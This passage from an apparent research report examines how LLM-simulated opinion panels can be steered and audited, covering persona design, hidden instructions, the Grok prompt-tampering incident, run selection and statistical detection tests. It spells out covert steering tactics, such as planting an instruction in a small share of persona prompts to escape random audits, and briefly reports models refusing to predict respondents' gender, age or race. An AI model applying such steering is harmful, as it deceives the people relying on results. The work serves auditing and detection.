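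The models' answers shifted much more than they gained in closeness to real respondents' answers. This is partly because Wedgwood and colleagues compared single answers with a spread of human answers, so the distance between them could not fall to zero on any question that divides people. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers also moved further when it predicted the person's answers than when it played the person, and came no closer to those of real respondents. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and the models did less well on trust in institutions and on democracy.

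The framing can also affect which answers an operator can count. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable answer to 86.1 per cent of questions when playing a person and to 79.0 per cent when predicting a person's answers.

An operator could therefore replace "answer as this resident" with "predict how this resident would answer" and defend the new wording as more accurate. That defence would have some support for three of these four models. The auditor would still need results from both framings, because a change that improves accuracy on average can shift the answers to a particular question in the direction the client prefers.

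### When a few cues decide the answer

People who match the same description often disagree, and models reproduce little of that disagreement. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes: country, nine personal circumstances such as age and income, and how important the person considered each of 21 values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the participants' own.

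They used the same regression method to predict human and simulated answers from the 31 attributes. The share of variance that a regression predicts is R². Because simulated answers can be more or less spread out than human ones, Suchecki and Florès converted it to a common scale:

explained variation = R² × (variance of simulated answers ÷ variance of human answers)

On this scale, the average variation explained by the attributes was 0.192 for humans, 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.617 for Gemini. The effect was strongest on questions about authority. When asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, GPT-5-mini had an R² of 0.814 and its answers had 1.494 times the human variance. Multiplying these gives 1.22, which means the personas alone produced more variation than the human answers contained in total. The human figure for the same question was 0.228.

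Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Careless survey answers could make people look less predictable than they are, but errors would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the whole gap with GPT-5-mini.

Asking the model the same question more times does not restore the missing disagreement. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas, 82.5 per cent of the variance was between personas and 17.5 per cent was between repeated answers for the same persona. The variation between repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the human variation that the attributes left unexplained. These shares are a better guide to an opinion panel than those from the ADHD or complaints studies because they come from ordinary survey questions and a realistic mix of people. However, this test did not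 vary the wording.

The researchers also estimated how much each attribute contributed. They added the attributes to the regression in many random orders and averaged the improvement from each one, a method called Shapley decomposition. GPT-5-mini relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. The importance of equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of the explained variation in support for reducing income differences, compared with 14 per cent among humans. Caring for nature accounted for 70 per cent of the explained variation in worry about climate change, compared with 48 per cent among humans.

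Averaged over the 15 questions, the strongest attribute accounted for about 36 per cent of the explained variation in both human and GPT-5-mini answers. But the explained variation was larger for the model, and more of it came from values. Country was the strongest predictor of human answers to most of the questions, but a much weaker predictor of GPT-5-mini's.

### Removing the strongest cues

A regression can show that an attribute predicts an answer without showing that the answer depends on it. To test for dependence, Suchecki and Florès took 1,000 personas and, for each question, withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers. For life satisfaction, these were feelings about household income, health and main activity. In one condition they deleted the three lines from the prompt. In another they kept the labels and replaced the values with "not recorded",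 to check whether shortening the prompt had caused any change in the answers. They also asked every question again with the full persona.

Deleting the attributes changed 53 per cent of the answers. Repeating an unchanged prompt changed 29.5 per cent, so replicate noise leaves much of the change unexplained. Explained variation fell from 0.427 to 0.230. The "not recorded" version gave similar results, which suggests that the missing information mattered more than the length of the prompt.

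After the deletion, GPT-5-mini's answers depended more on the other 28 attributes, which explained 23.0% of the variation, up from 18.4% with the full persona. In an earlier version of the experiment that removed only the strongest attribute, the next one in the ranking became the strongest for 13 of the 15 questions.

The answers also became more uniform. The most common answer to each question made up 45 per cent of responses with the full persona and 55 per cent after the deletion. A panel can therefore look more united because its personas contain less relevant information, and a reader could not tell this from the results.

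The effect varied a lot between questions. For life satisfaction and loyalty to the country's leaders, only about a tenth of the explained variation remained after the deletion. For whether to admit immigrants from other ethnic groups, the explained variation increased by about a quarter. The experiment does not show how far a panel's average would move, because individual answers can change in opposite directions and cancel out. It also covered only one small model. The values were always listed just before the question, which may have increased their influence.

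### Accurate personas, different results

Operators must choose which attributes a persona includes, and the choice affects the results. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared six ways of choosing five attributes for a persona. They tested each method with six open-weight models on 20 questions from each of four surveys from the United States and Germany. Attributes that correlated with the answer in human data, or that helped a statistical model predict it, brought the panel closer to the real distribution than attributes chosen by a language model did. The method of choosing mattered most on questions that divided people.

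The language models were also inconsistent when asked to choose attributes. Llama-3.3-70B was the most stable, yet even the attribute it chose most often for a question appeared in only 58 per cent of runs on average. An operator who leaves the choice to a model may therefore get a different set of personas each time, without intending to change the result.

The effect of one attribute also depends on the others. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that adding nationality had a large effect on personas made from attributes such as age and education, but only a modest one on personas that described the individual's values. It also reports that describing values gave more accurate results than describing demographics. An operator therefore has a good reason to include values, although they dominated GPT-5-mini's answers.

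Suppose 60 per cent of the town's residents said in a survey that they care about nature, and 70 per cent said that they depend on a car. Suppose mentioning care for nature raises a simulated resident's probability of a yes by 10 points, and mentioning the car lowers it by 10. An operator who mentions nature wherever it applies raises the panel's result by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, while one who mentions the car instead lowers it by 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The results differ by 13 points, although both panels represent the same residents and every statement about them is true.

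Part of this gap arises because the prompts mention the attribute only for residents who have it. If the operator also states which residents do not care about nature, and this lowers their probability by 10 points, the overall effect falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. An auditor should therefore check whether every persona states if the resident has the attribute, or whether the attribute is mentioned only where it moves the answer in one direction.

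Rewording can have a similar effect. "Cares about nature" and "worries about pollution from traffic" might both be fair summaries of the same survey answer, but the second is much closer in meaning to the question about cars. If GPT-5-mini's reliance on similar meanings carries over to other models, the second phrase will move the panel's answers further.

Comparing the personas with the survey data would not reveal this, because the personas are accurate. The auditor also needs the list of attributes that the operator could have used, and should rerun the panel with each influential attribute removed from every persona. No selection is neutral, since leaving out car ownership is as much a choice as including it. But an operator can choose attributes by a rule fixed before seeing any answers, such as picking those that correlate with human answers to a similar question. If the operator tried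 several sets of attributes, the auditor should ask for the results from all of them.

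## How have such answers been steered on purpose, and by how much?

An operator can steer the panel with true statements by picking persona attributes for their effect. It could instead add a hidden instruction, reword the question, train the model further, or run the panel many times and publish only the result it prefers. An auditor who sees every prompt would find very different traces of these methods.

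| Route | What the operator controls | What the prompts show |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The system prompt, or an extra line in the persona prompts | The instruction itself |
| Persona attributes | Which facts about each resident the prompt mentions | Accurate descriptions |
| Question wording | The phrasing, or the order of the options | An ordinary question |
| Further training | The model's internal parameters | Nothing unusual |
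| Selection among runs | Which result to publish | One ordinary configuration |

Deliberate changes to question wording and option order can shift answers as much as accidental ones do, by about 20 points in one small model.

Steering by further training is harder to detect. It leaves the system prompt, the personas and the question unchanged, so publishing them in full would not reveal it. Researchers use further training to make simulated panels more accurate. Jamie Cummins, in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, cites Cao and colleagues (2025), who trained models on answers to international surveys and brought their response distributions closer to those of real people. An operator could use the same method with survey answers chosen because they lean the way the operator wants.

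### One added sentence

A hidden instruction can have a very large effect on answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) studied bots that pass as human respondents in online surveys. The bots work much like simulated citizens, although they pose a different problem from a panel that everyone knows is simulated. OpenAI's o4-mini received a randomly drawn persona, with traits such as age, education, income and party, and answered as that person.

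Westwood asked the model 300 times to name America's main military rival, giving it a new persona each time. With the basic prompt, 86.3 per cent of the answers named China and 13.7 per cent named Russia. Westwood then added one sentence telling the model never to answer in a way that was explicitly or implicitly negative toward China. The share naming China fell to 11.7 per cent, and the share naming Russia rose to 88.0 per cent. When Russia replaced China in the added sentence, every answer named China.

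The added sentence moved the result by 75 points without mentioning the military, rivals or, in the first version, Russia. An auditor who searched the prompt for words from the question would have found nothing.

Most instructions would probably move answers less than this. The model in effect had two countries to choose from, so an instruction that ruled out one left almost no choice but the other. If a prompt said that a town's residents care about clean air, a simulated shopkeeper could still oppose closing the centre to cars.

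But an operator rarely needs a shift of 75 points, and can get a smaller one by giving a strong instruction to only some of the simulated citizens. If the instruction moves the answers of those who receive it by 75 points, adding it to 8 per cent of the persona prompts moves the panel's overall result by 0.08 × 75 = 6 points. In a panel of 1,000, that means altering 80 prompts. An auditor who read 20 prompts at random would have a 19 per cent chance (0.92²⁰) of seeing none of the altered ones.

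### Grok in May 2025

In May 2025, users of the social network X discovered a hidden instruction in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it affected answers on unrelated subjects. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. One reply, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), was to a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics.

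xAI published an explanation the next day. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change. The company also said that whoever made it had got around the usual code review, and promised new checks on employees' edits to the prompt.

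xAI did not name the person. It also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), and it later posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

The time of the change, the description of it and the claim that it was unauthorised all come from the company whose product misbehaved. If the claim is true, the company did not know about an instruction that its chatbot was following. The operator of a simulated panel could likewise be unaware that an employee had steered the panel's answers, and so sincerely deny any steering.

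Users noticed the instruction because they ask Grok about so many subjects that it soon affected answers to unrelated questions. A panel operator asks only a short list of questions, usually on one subject. If a clumsy instruction made every simulated resident talk about exhaust fumes, a council that had asked only about traffic might mistake this for a strong local opinion. To detect such an instruction, an auditor would have to ask about unrelated subjects deliberately.

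An instruction can have a much more extreme effect than its writer intended, so the effect is also a poor guide to what the writer wanted. In July 2025, xAI removed a directive from Grok's system prompt after the chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. He thought xAI's changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

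### Choosing among defensible configurations

An operator can steer answers without an instruction by selecting among runs. Cummins measured in two studies how much room there is for such selection.

The first used 85 people who had filled in two psychological questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other compared gut feelings toward African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people under 252 configurations, which covered every combination of four choices:

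- nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini
- two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures, depending on the model
- no personal details, only age and gender, or an extensive description
- all the questions in one prompt, one prompt per questionnaire, or one per question

A researcher could defend nearly any of these combinations. Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a weak positive correlation of 0.26. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the 232 configurations that gave usable results. An operator could therefore have reported that people who believe in a just world have a strong racial preference in one direction, in the other, or none.

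Small changes moved the result a long way. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. With everything else unchanged, the correlation fell to 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and to −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of this is chance, because Cummins ran each configuration only once and a correlation among 85 people is imprecise. But chance in the model's sampling can't explain most of it, because the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of zero, which leaves little randomness, covered the same range.

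The typical configuration did almost as well as a sample of real people. Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two random halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24 for the human halves and 0.26 for the configurations. On average, 45 per cent of the configurations beat the human half in a given split, and at least one did so in 99.7 per cent of splits. An operator who tries them all can therefore almost always find one to advertise as more accurate than a human sample.

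That advantage may disappear on new data. Cummins also picked the configuration that best matched one half of the sample, where it gave a correlation of 0.169 and the human correlation was 0.165. In the other half, the same configuration gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357.

Even an operator required to be accurate could choose the measure of accuracy that favours the configuration it already prefers. Configurations that were better at ranking people by their belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires.

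### Re-running a published result

The second study tested whether the same flexibility affects published work. Argyle and colleagues had given GPT-3 all but one of a person's answers to an American election survey and asked it to predict the missing one. They then compared how answers such as party and vote were related in the simulated and human data. Cummins repeated this for 500 of the respondents under 66 configurations, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information about each person.

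The comparison uses Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one fully determines the other). Each configuration gives a V for every pair of questions, and Cummins correlated these values with the values from human answers. A high correlation means that questions that are closely related among people are also closely related in the panel.

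For the original GPT-3 data, this correlation was 0.72. Across the 53 configurations with enough usable answers, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The other 13 had too few usable answers because the models refused to predict someone's gender, age or race. Without those three questions, all 66 configurations were usable, and the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with a narrative description of each person. At that temperature, the same model with full personal details had performed poorly in the first study. So a configuration's good result on one task doesn't justify using it for another, although an operator could easily claim that it does.

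These ranges describe relationships between answers and can't be converted into a shift in support for a policy. Cummins also wasn't steering the answers, and published the results from every configuration.

### Why the published prompt looks innocent

Suppose that harmless rewordings of a question move a panel's share of yes answers up and down around an average of 50 per cent, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. An operator who tries one wording will get 50 per cent on average. An operator who tries several and keeps the highest result will get more:

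| Wordings tried | Average of the highest result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 53.5% |
| 20 | 55.6% |
| 100 | 57.5% |

Every wording in this example is fair, so the published prompt contains nothing for an auditor to object to.

Rerunning the panel can help an auditor check whether the operator published a lucky run, but not whether the operator picked the wording for its result. If the operator had kept one wording and repeated the run until chance produced a high figure, a fresh run would on average give a lower one. But a favourable wording really does produce more yeses, so the auditor's rerun will produce them too.

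The operator may not realise that they are selecting results. Someone who expects most residents to support a car-free centre might see 48 per cent, suspect a badly worded question, and reword it. At 55 per cent, the same person would see nothing to fix and stop. This can bias the result as much as steering, but it isn't steering because nobody set out to move the answers. A complete log of the runs would show that the operator stopped at a convenient point, but not why. Registering the configuration before seeing any results would prevent both deliberate and unintentional selection.

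### What US federal rules prohibit

US rules on AI procurement face the same difficulty with intent. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Office of Management and Budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order.

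A lean therefore breaks this rule only if it is both deliberate and concealed. One that a model picked up in training without anyone choosing it doesn't break the rule, nor does a deliberate one that the user asked for or can readily see. The size of the shift, which is what a sensitivity audit measures, makes no difference.

The exception for users fits a chatbot better than a panel. Suppose the council asks the operator to tell the model that residents care most about clean air. The council is arguably the end user, so the judgment would count as "prompted" and the rule would allow it. But a resident who reads the result in the local newspaper didn't prompt the model and can't see the instruction.

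Selection among runs is an even worse fit. The operator chose the wording intentionally, but it's unclear whether a fair question "encodes" a judgment. The user can see the question but not the versions the operator threw away.

To establish intent, an agency needs information from the vendor. Vought's memo requires agencies to request a use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. None of these has to include the system prompt. Agencies can also choose to ask about system prompts, the vendor's own bias tests and any changes made by a reseller. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

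Newer contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, depend less on intent. The June 2026 draft still prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma". According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the draft listed several ways of doing this: training data selection, fine-tuning (further training), the documents a model looks up, system prompts and other configuration choices.

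The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, dropped the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. An agency can apply these terms without proving that anyone meant to bias the model.

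The wording may change again because GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order's principles remain part of federal purchasing. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance to support them.

The GSA terms probably wouldn't cover a simulated poll anyway. They don't normally cover AI that a contractor uses internally and that the government neither receives nor accesses. An agency that pays a polling firm for a set of percentages receives only the model's output.

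### Steering and detection in the same experiment

Government tests for bias, such as an auditor's, are useful against steering only if they can distinguish it from harmless variation. Westwood compared prompts known to contain a particular sentence with prompts that lacked it, and showed how far that one sentence can move answers. Cummins showed how much results vary between reasonable configurations when nobody is trying to steer them. Neither experiment measured how many panels auditors classify correctly when given a mix of steered and unsteered ones.

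Such an experiment would have to include changes that are not intended to steer the answers but move them as far as the steering does. Otherwise the auditors could succeed by flagging the largest shifts. Catching a 75-point swing that way would be little evidence that they could explain a six-point rise.

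## How can a test ignore harmless rewording and still notice a real shift?

An ordinary significance test checks whether two prompts give the same response distribution. With a large enough sample, it will nearly always detect a difference, because almost any edit slightly changes a language model's probabilities. To look for steering, an auditor must instead test whether the audited system differs from a trusted one by more than harmless rewording can explain.

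### Why enough answers make any rewording significant

A small change in wording can shift a model's answers. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, two prompts about the statistician Ronald Fisher. The first was "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?", and the second added dots to the initials and asked whether he was "a great man". The probability of a yes was about 0.870 for the first prompt and 0.948 for the second, based on 168,700 answers to each.

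In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis (the claim that the data might disprove) is that the two probabilities are equal. The auditor divides the observed difference by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/r + p₂(1 − p₂)/r)

Here r is the number of answers to each prompt. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that if the probabilities were equal, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20. For the Fisher prompts, z would be about 1.9 with 100 answers to each prompt and 6.1 with 1,000. The rewording has the same effect in both cases, but the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it.

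Simulated panels easily reach such numbers. If 200 citizens answer a question 25 times each, the panel produces 5,000 answers, and a two-point difference between two wordings is already statistically significant.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a more elaborate test for free-text answers. It samples several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then checks whether answers to different prompts are less similar in meaning than answers to the same prompt. This separates the effect of the prompt from the randomness of sampling and measures the size of the effect. But the null hypothesis is still that the edit changed nothing, so the test can correctly reject it because of an edit that no council would care about.

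### A null hypothesis with room for rewording

Acharyya and colleagues instead use a composite null hypothesis, which covers a whole set of probabilities. The auditor lists prompts that should count as the same question, and the null hypothesis includes every response distribution that those prompts produce. For yes/no answers, the two hypotheses are:

H₀: p′ is in P₀
H₁: p′ is not in P₀

Here p′ is the probability of a yes to the prompt under test, and P₀ is the set of probabilities that harmless versions produce. Nobody knows P₀ in advance, so the auditor takes a sample of m harmless prompts, draws r answers to each and to the tested prompt, and calculates:

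T = min |pⱼ − p′|

T is the distance between the tested prompt's yes share and the nearest yes share from a harmless prompt. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a cut-off, ε.

Suppose an auditor writes ten versions of the question about closing the town centre to cars and asks the same 200 simulated citizens each version 25 times. In the reference configuration, the share answering yes ranges from 46 to 57 per cent across the ten versions. The auditor must decide how far an audited share must be from all ten reference shares to count as unusual.

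If the cut-off is too small, a harmless version that falls in a gap between the sampled ones will cause a false alarm. Acharyya and colleagues assume that harmless prompts are spread evenly between a lowest probability a and a highest probability b. A harmless prompt at the very edge of that range has neighbours on only one side, so each sampled prompt has a probability of ε/(b − a) of landing within ε of it. The probability that all m of them miss is (1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ. Setting this equal to the false-alarm rate that the auditor will accept, α, gives the cut-off:

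ε = (b − a) × (1 − α^(1/m))

With a range of 11 points, ten versions and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, ε is about 2.8 points. If the auditor tests only one version in the audited system and gets 54 per cent, the result passes, because it lies inside the reference range and one point from the nearest reference share. A result of 62 per cent would fail, because the nearest reference share is 57 per cent, five points away.

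This calculation treats the measured shares as exact, and allowing for sampling error takes many more answers. The upper limit that Acharyya and colleagues prove for the false-alarm rate includes a term of 2m/√r. With ten versions (m) and 5,000 answers to each (r), that term alone is 0.28. Getting it below 0.05 would take more than 160,000 answers per version. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower than this limit, but an auditor with a panel of ordinary size can't use the proof to show that it is low.

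Acharyya and colleagues tried the method on the Fisher question. Their harmless rewordings combined different forms of his name, with or without an academic title, and small changes such as "worked as a" for "was a". They then tested three prompts, which called him a statistician, a geneticist and a eugenicist. The new test greatly reduced the unwanted rejections caused by the dots in his initials. It still detected the change to "eugenicist" and, when the budget was large enough, the smaller change to "geneticist". At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the theoretical guarantee required at least two million answers. Generating all the experiment's answers took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200.

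Allowing more rewordings makes a real shift harder to detect. With the cut-off and the number of answers per prompt fixed, each new version may be closer to the tested share than the earlier ones, so T can only fall or stay the same. The auditor can compensate by lowering the cut-off, but must then measure each version more precisely. In the theory, the number of answers per version, r, has to grow faster than the square of the number of versions, m. Doubling the number of versions therefore takes more than four times as many answers to each, and more than eight times as many in total.

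A test with a composite null can also miss steering. Suppose the operator's published wording would get 48 per cent without interference, and a hidden instruction raises it to 54. A harmless rewording could have produced the same figure, so an auditor who knows only the 54 is right to pass it. To detect the instruction, the auditor has to compare the two systems on several versions of the question.

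### Why 1,000 citizens are not 1,000 independent observations

Counting citizens is an unreliable way to make that comparison, because a change of wording can push most of the panel in the same direction at once. If 700 out of 1,000 simulated citizens say yes more often in the audited system than in the reference system, that would be overwhelming evidence of a real shift only if their answers varied independently.

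Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, built a statistical model of this shared shift. They had simulated shoppers respond to messages from customers who wanted to buy sneakers or boots, and say whether they would be interested in the product themselves. In their model, shopper i's probability of saying yes to paraphrase j is:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

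The logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)), and a shift on this scale always keeps the probability between 0 and 1. A shift of 0.4 takes a shopper from 50 to 60 per cent, or from 90 to 93. Here pᵢ is the shopper's underlying probability, uⱼ is a paraphrase's effect on everyone, and eᵢⱼ is its extra effect on that one shopper. For the second product, the model adds a constant representing a real difference in preference.

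The parameter ρ (rho) is the share of the wording variance that all the shoppers have in common. If the total wording variance is σ², a single paraphrase shifts the average of N shoppers with a variance of:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding shoppers shrinks only the second part. Helm and Priebe estimated ρ at 0.45 for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model. At that value, going from 200 shoppers to 1,000 reduces this variance by only half a per cent, and 1,000 shoppers average out the effects of wording only about as well as 2.2 independent ones would. Across the nine models for which they could estimate ρ, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.48. Even at 0.09, 1,000 shoppers are equivalent to only about 11 independent ones.

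Psychologists have made the same mistake with human subjects. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined brain-scan studies in which many people look at the same few pictures or words. The usual analysis allows for differences between people but not between pictures, so the effect of one unusually striking picture can be mistaken for an effect of its whole category. In simulations with moderate differences between pictures, adding people made the usual analysis more misleading. Accounting for those differences reduced the standardised effect by 17 per cent with 16 people and 64 pictures, and by 67 per cent with 64 people and 16 pictures.

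The problem disappears if every participant sees different pictures, because no single picture can affect everyone. An auditor could likewise give each simulated citizen a different paraphrase, but would need 200 acceptable versions of the question for 200 citizens.

Helm and Priebe measured how often standard tests raise false alarms. They split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Since both halves described sneakers, a valid test at the 5 per cent level should have found a preference in about 5 per cent of trials. The sign test counts how many shoppers lean each way and treats each shopper as an independent coin toss. With 50 shoppers, it found a preference in 31 to 72 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and replicates, excluding one tiny model that always said yes. In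 some settings, both the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for how strongly each shopper leans, had false-alarm rates above 80 per cent.

### Flipping the signs

Helm and Priebe treat each paraphrase, rather than each shopper, as one observation. They average over all the shoppers to get one difference per paraphrase, then average those differences. If the two products are equally popular, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so they flip the signs at random many times. The p-value is the proportion of these repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. In the sneaker experiment with 50 shoppers, this test raised false alarms in 2 to 8 per cent of trials.

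An auditor can adapt the test by comparing two systems on one question instead of two messages in one system. In the running example, the auditor puts the same ten versions to the same 200 citizens, 25 times each, in both the reference and the audited system:

| Version | Reference, % yes | Audited, % yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | +6 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| 3 | 50 | 57 | +7 |
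| 4 | 57 | 62 | +5 |
| 5 | 46 | 53 | +7 |
| 6 | 53 | 58 | +5 |
| 7 | 49 | 56 | +7 |
| 8 | 56 | 61 | +5 |
| 9 | 51 | 58 | +7 |
| 10 | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| Mean | 52 | 58 | +6 |

Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns. Only two, all positive and all negative, give an average at least 6 points from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The shift is clear even though four of the ten audited shares lie within the reference range of 46 to 57.

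The test can do both because it pairs the two systems' results for each version. The reference shares have a standard deviation of 3.7 points because some versions get more yeses than others. Those versions also get more yeses in the audited system, so most of this variation cancels out in the differences, which have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. With pairing, the standard error of the six-point gap is 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 if the auditor ignored the pairing and compared the two averages.

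Wording effects cancel only when both systems get the same versions. In Helm and Priebe's sneaker experiment, the two halves contained different paraphrases, so the effects did not cancel, which helps explain why the sign test failed so badly. Even with pairing, it isn't safe to count citizens, because the two systems may react differently to a particular version, and all 200 citizens may share that reaction.

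The number of versions limits how strong the evidence can be. Five versions give only 32 patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the shift is and however many citizens answer. The auditor needs at least six versions to reach the 5 per cent level and eight to reach 1 per cent. A single version that moves the opposite way also weakens the evidence. If version 2 had moved five points down instead of up, the average difference would be 5 points, ten of the 1,024 patterns would be at least as extreme, and the p-value would rise to about 0.01.

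With ten versions, a computer can check every pattern and find the exact p-value. With 30 versions there are about a billion patterns, so the auditor would normally take a random sample. *How do my distributions differ?* (2026) recommends adding one to both the number of extreme patterns in the sample and the total sampled, which keeps the false-alarm rate from exceeding its limit. Helm and Priebe's published formula omits this correction.

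The method also requires the differences to be independent and, if there is no real shift, symmetric around zero (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). Ten versions that differ only in their commas would provide little more evidence than one version, so an auditor should write versions that differ substantially in vocabulary and sentence structure. Treating related results as independent can produce many false positives, as Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. Researchers often compare two prediction methods by repeatedly dividing the same data into training and test sets, then treat the overlapping results as independent. In simulations where the two methods were equally good, common tests found a difference 19 per cent of the time after one round of ten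 divisions and 77 per cent after 30 rounds.

A small p-value shows that a shift is consistent, not that it is large or that anyone intended it. If every version had moved by only half a point in the same direction, the p-value would still be 2/1,024.

### Extra versions or extra replicates?

Auditors with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more versions of the question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for how each choice affects the error. For a fixed panel on one model, its main terms are:

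error variance = W/V + C/(N × V) + S/(N × V × R)

V is the number of versions, N is the number of citizens, and R is the number of replicates. W is the variance from wording effects shared by all citizens, C is the variance from wording effects specific to each citizen, and S is the variance between replicates.

The last term, the variance due to replicates, depends only on the total number of answers. In the running example, each system gives 10 × 200 × 25 = 50,000 answers. The auditor could get the same total from 50 versions with 5 replicates each, which would leave the last term unchanged and reduce the other two by four-fifths.

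Taken to its limit, this argument leads to collecting a single answer to each version. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives that result for a related measurement problem, assuming that new prompts can be obtained without effort or expense. That assumption doesn't hold for an auditor, because someone has to write each version and check its meaning.

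Helm and Priebe's experiment shows the same advantage. The table gives the power of their sign-flip test, meaning how often it detected a difference in interest between sneakers and boots, with 50 shoppers:

| Model | 5 paraphrases, 5 replicates | 5 paraphrases, 20 replicates | 20 paraphrases, 5 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
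| Mistral Large | 17% | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen 8B | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen 14B | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

Quadrupling the replicates made almost no difference, while quadrupling the paraphrases helped with every model shown. Three smaller Qwen models gave nearly the same answer every time, and the test almost never detected a difference in them, whatever its design.

An exact sign-flip test can never reach the 5 per cent level with only five paraphrases, so the results for five can't have come from one. Sampling the sign patterns at random might explain an occasional rejection, but not a rate of 67 per cent. The comparison is still evidence for using more paraphrases, since an exact test with five would have had no power.

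Helm and Priebe also simulated many ways of dividing a budget between paraphrases and shoppers, and in nearly all settings the best division used ten times as many paraphrases as shoppers. A pollster can't use a ratio that high, because the simulated citizens also have to represent the town.

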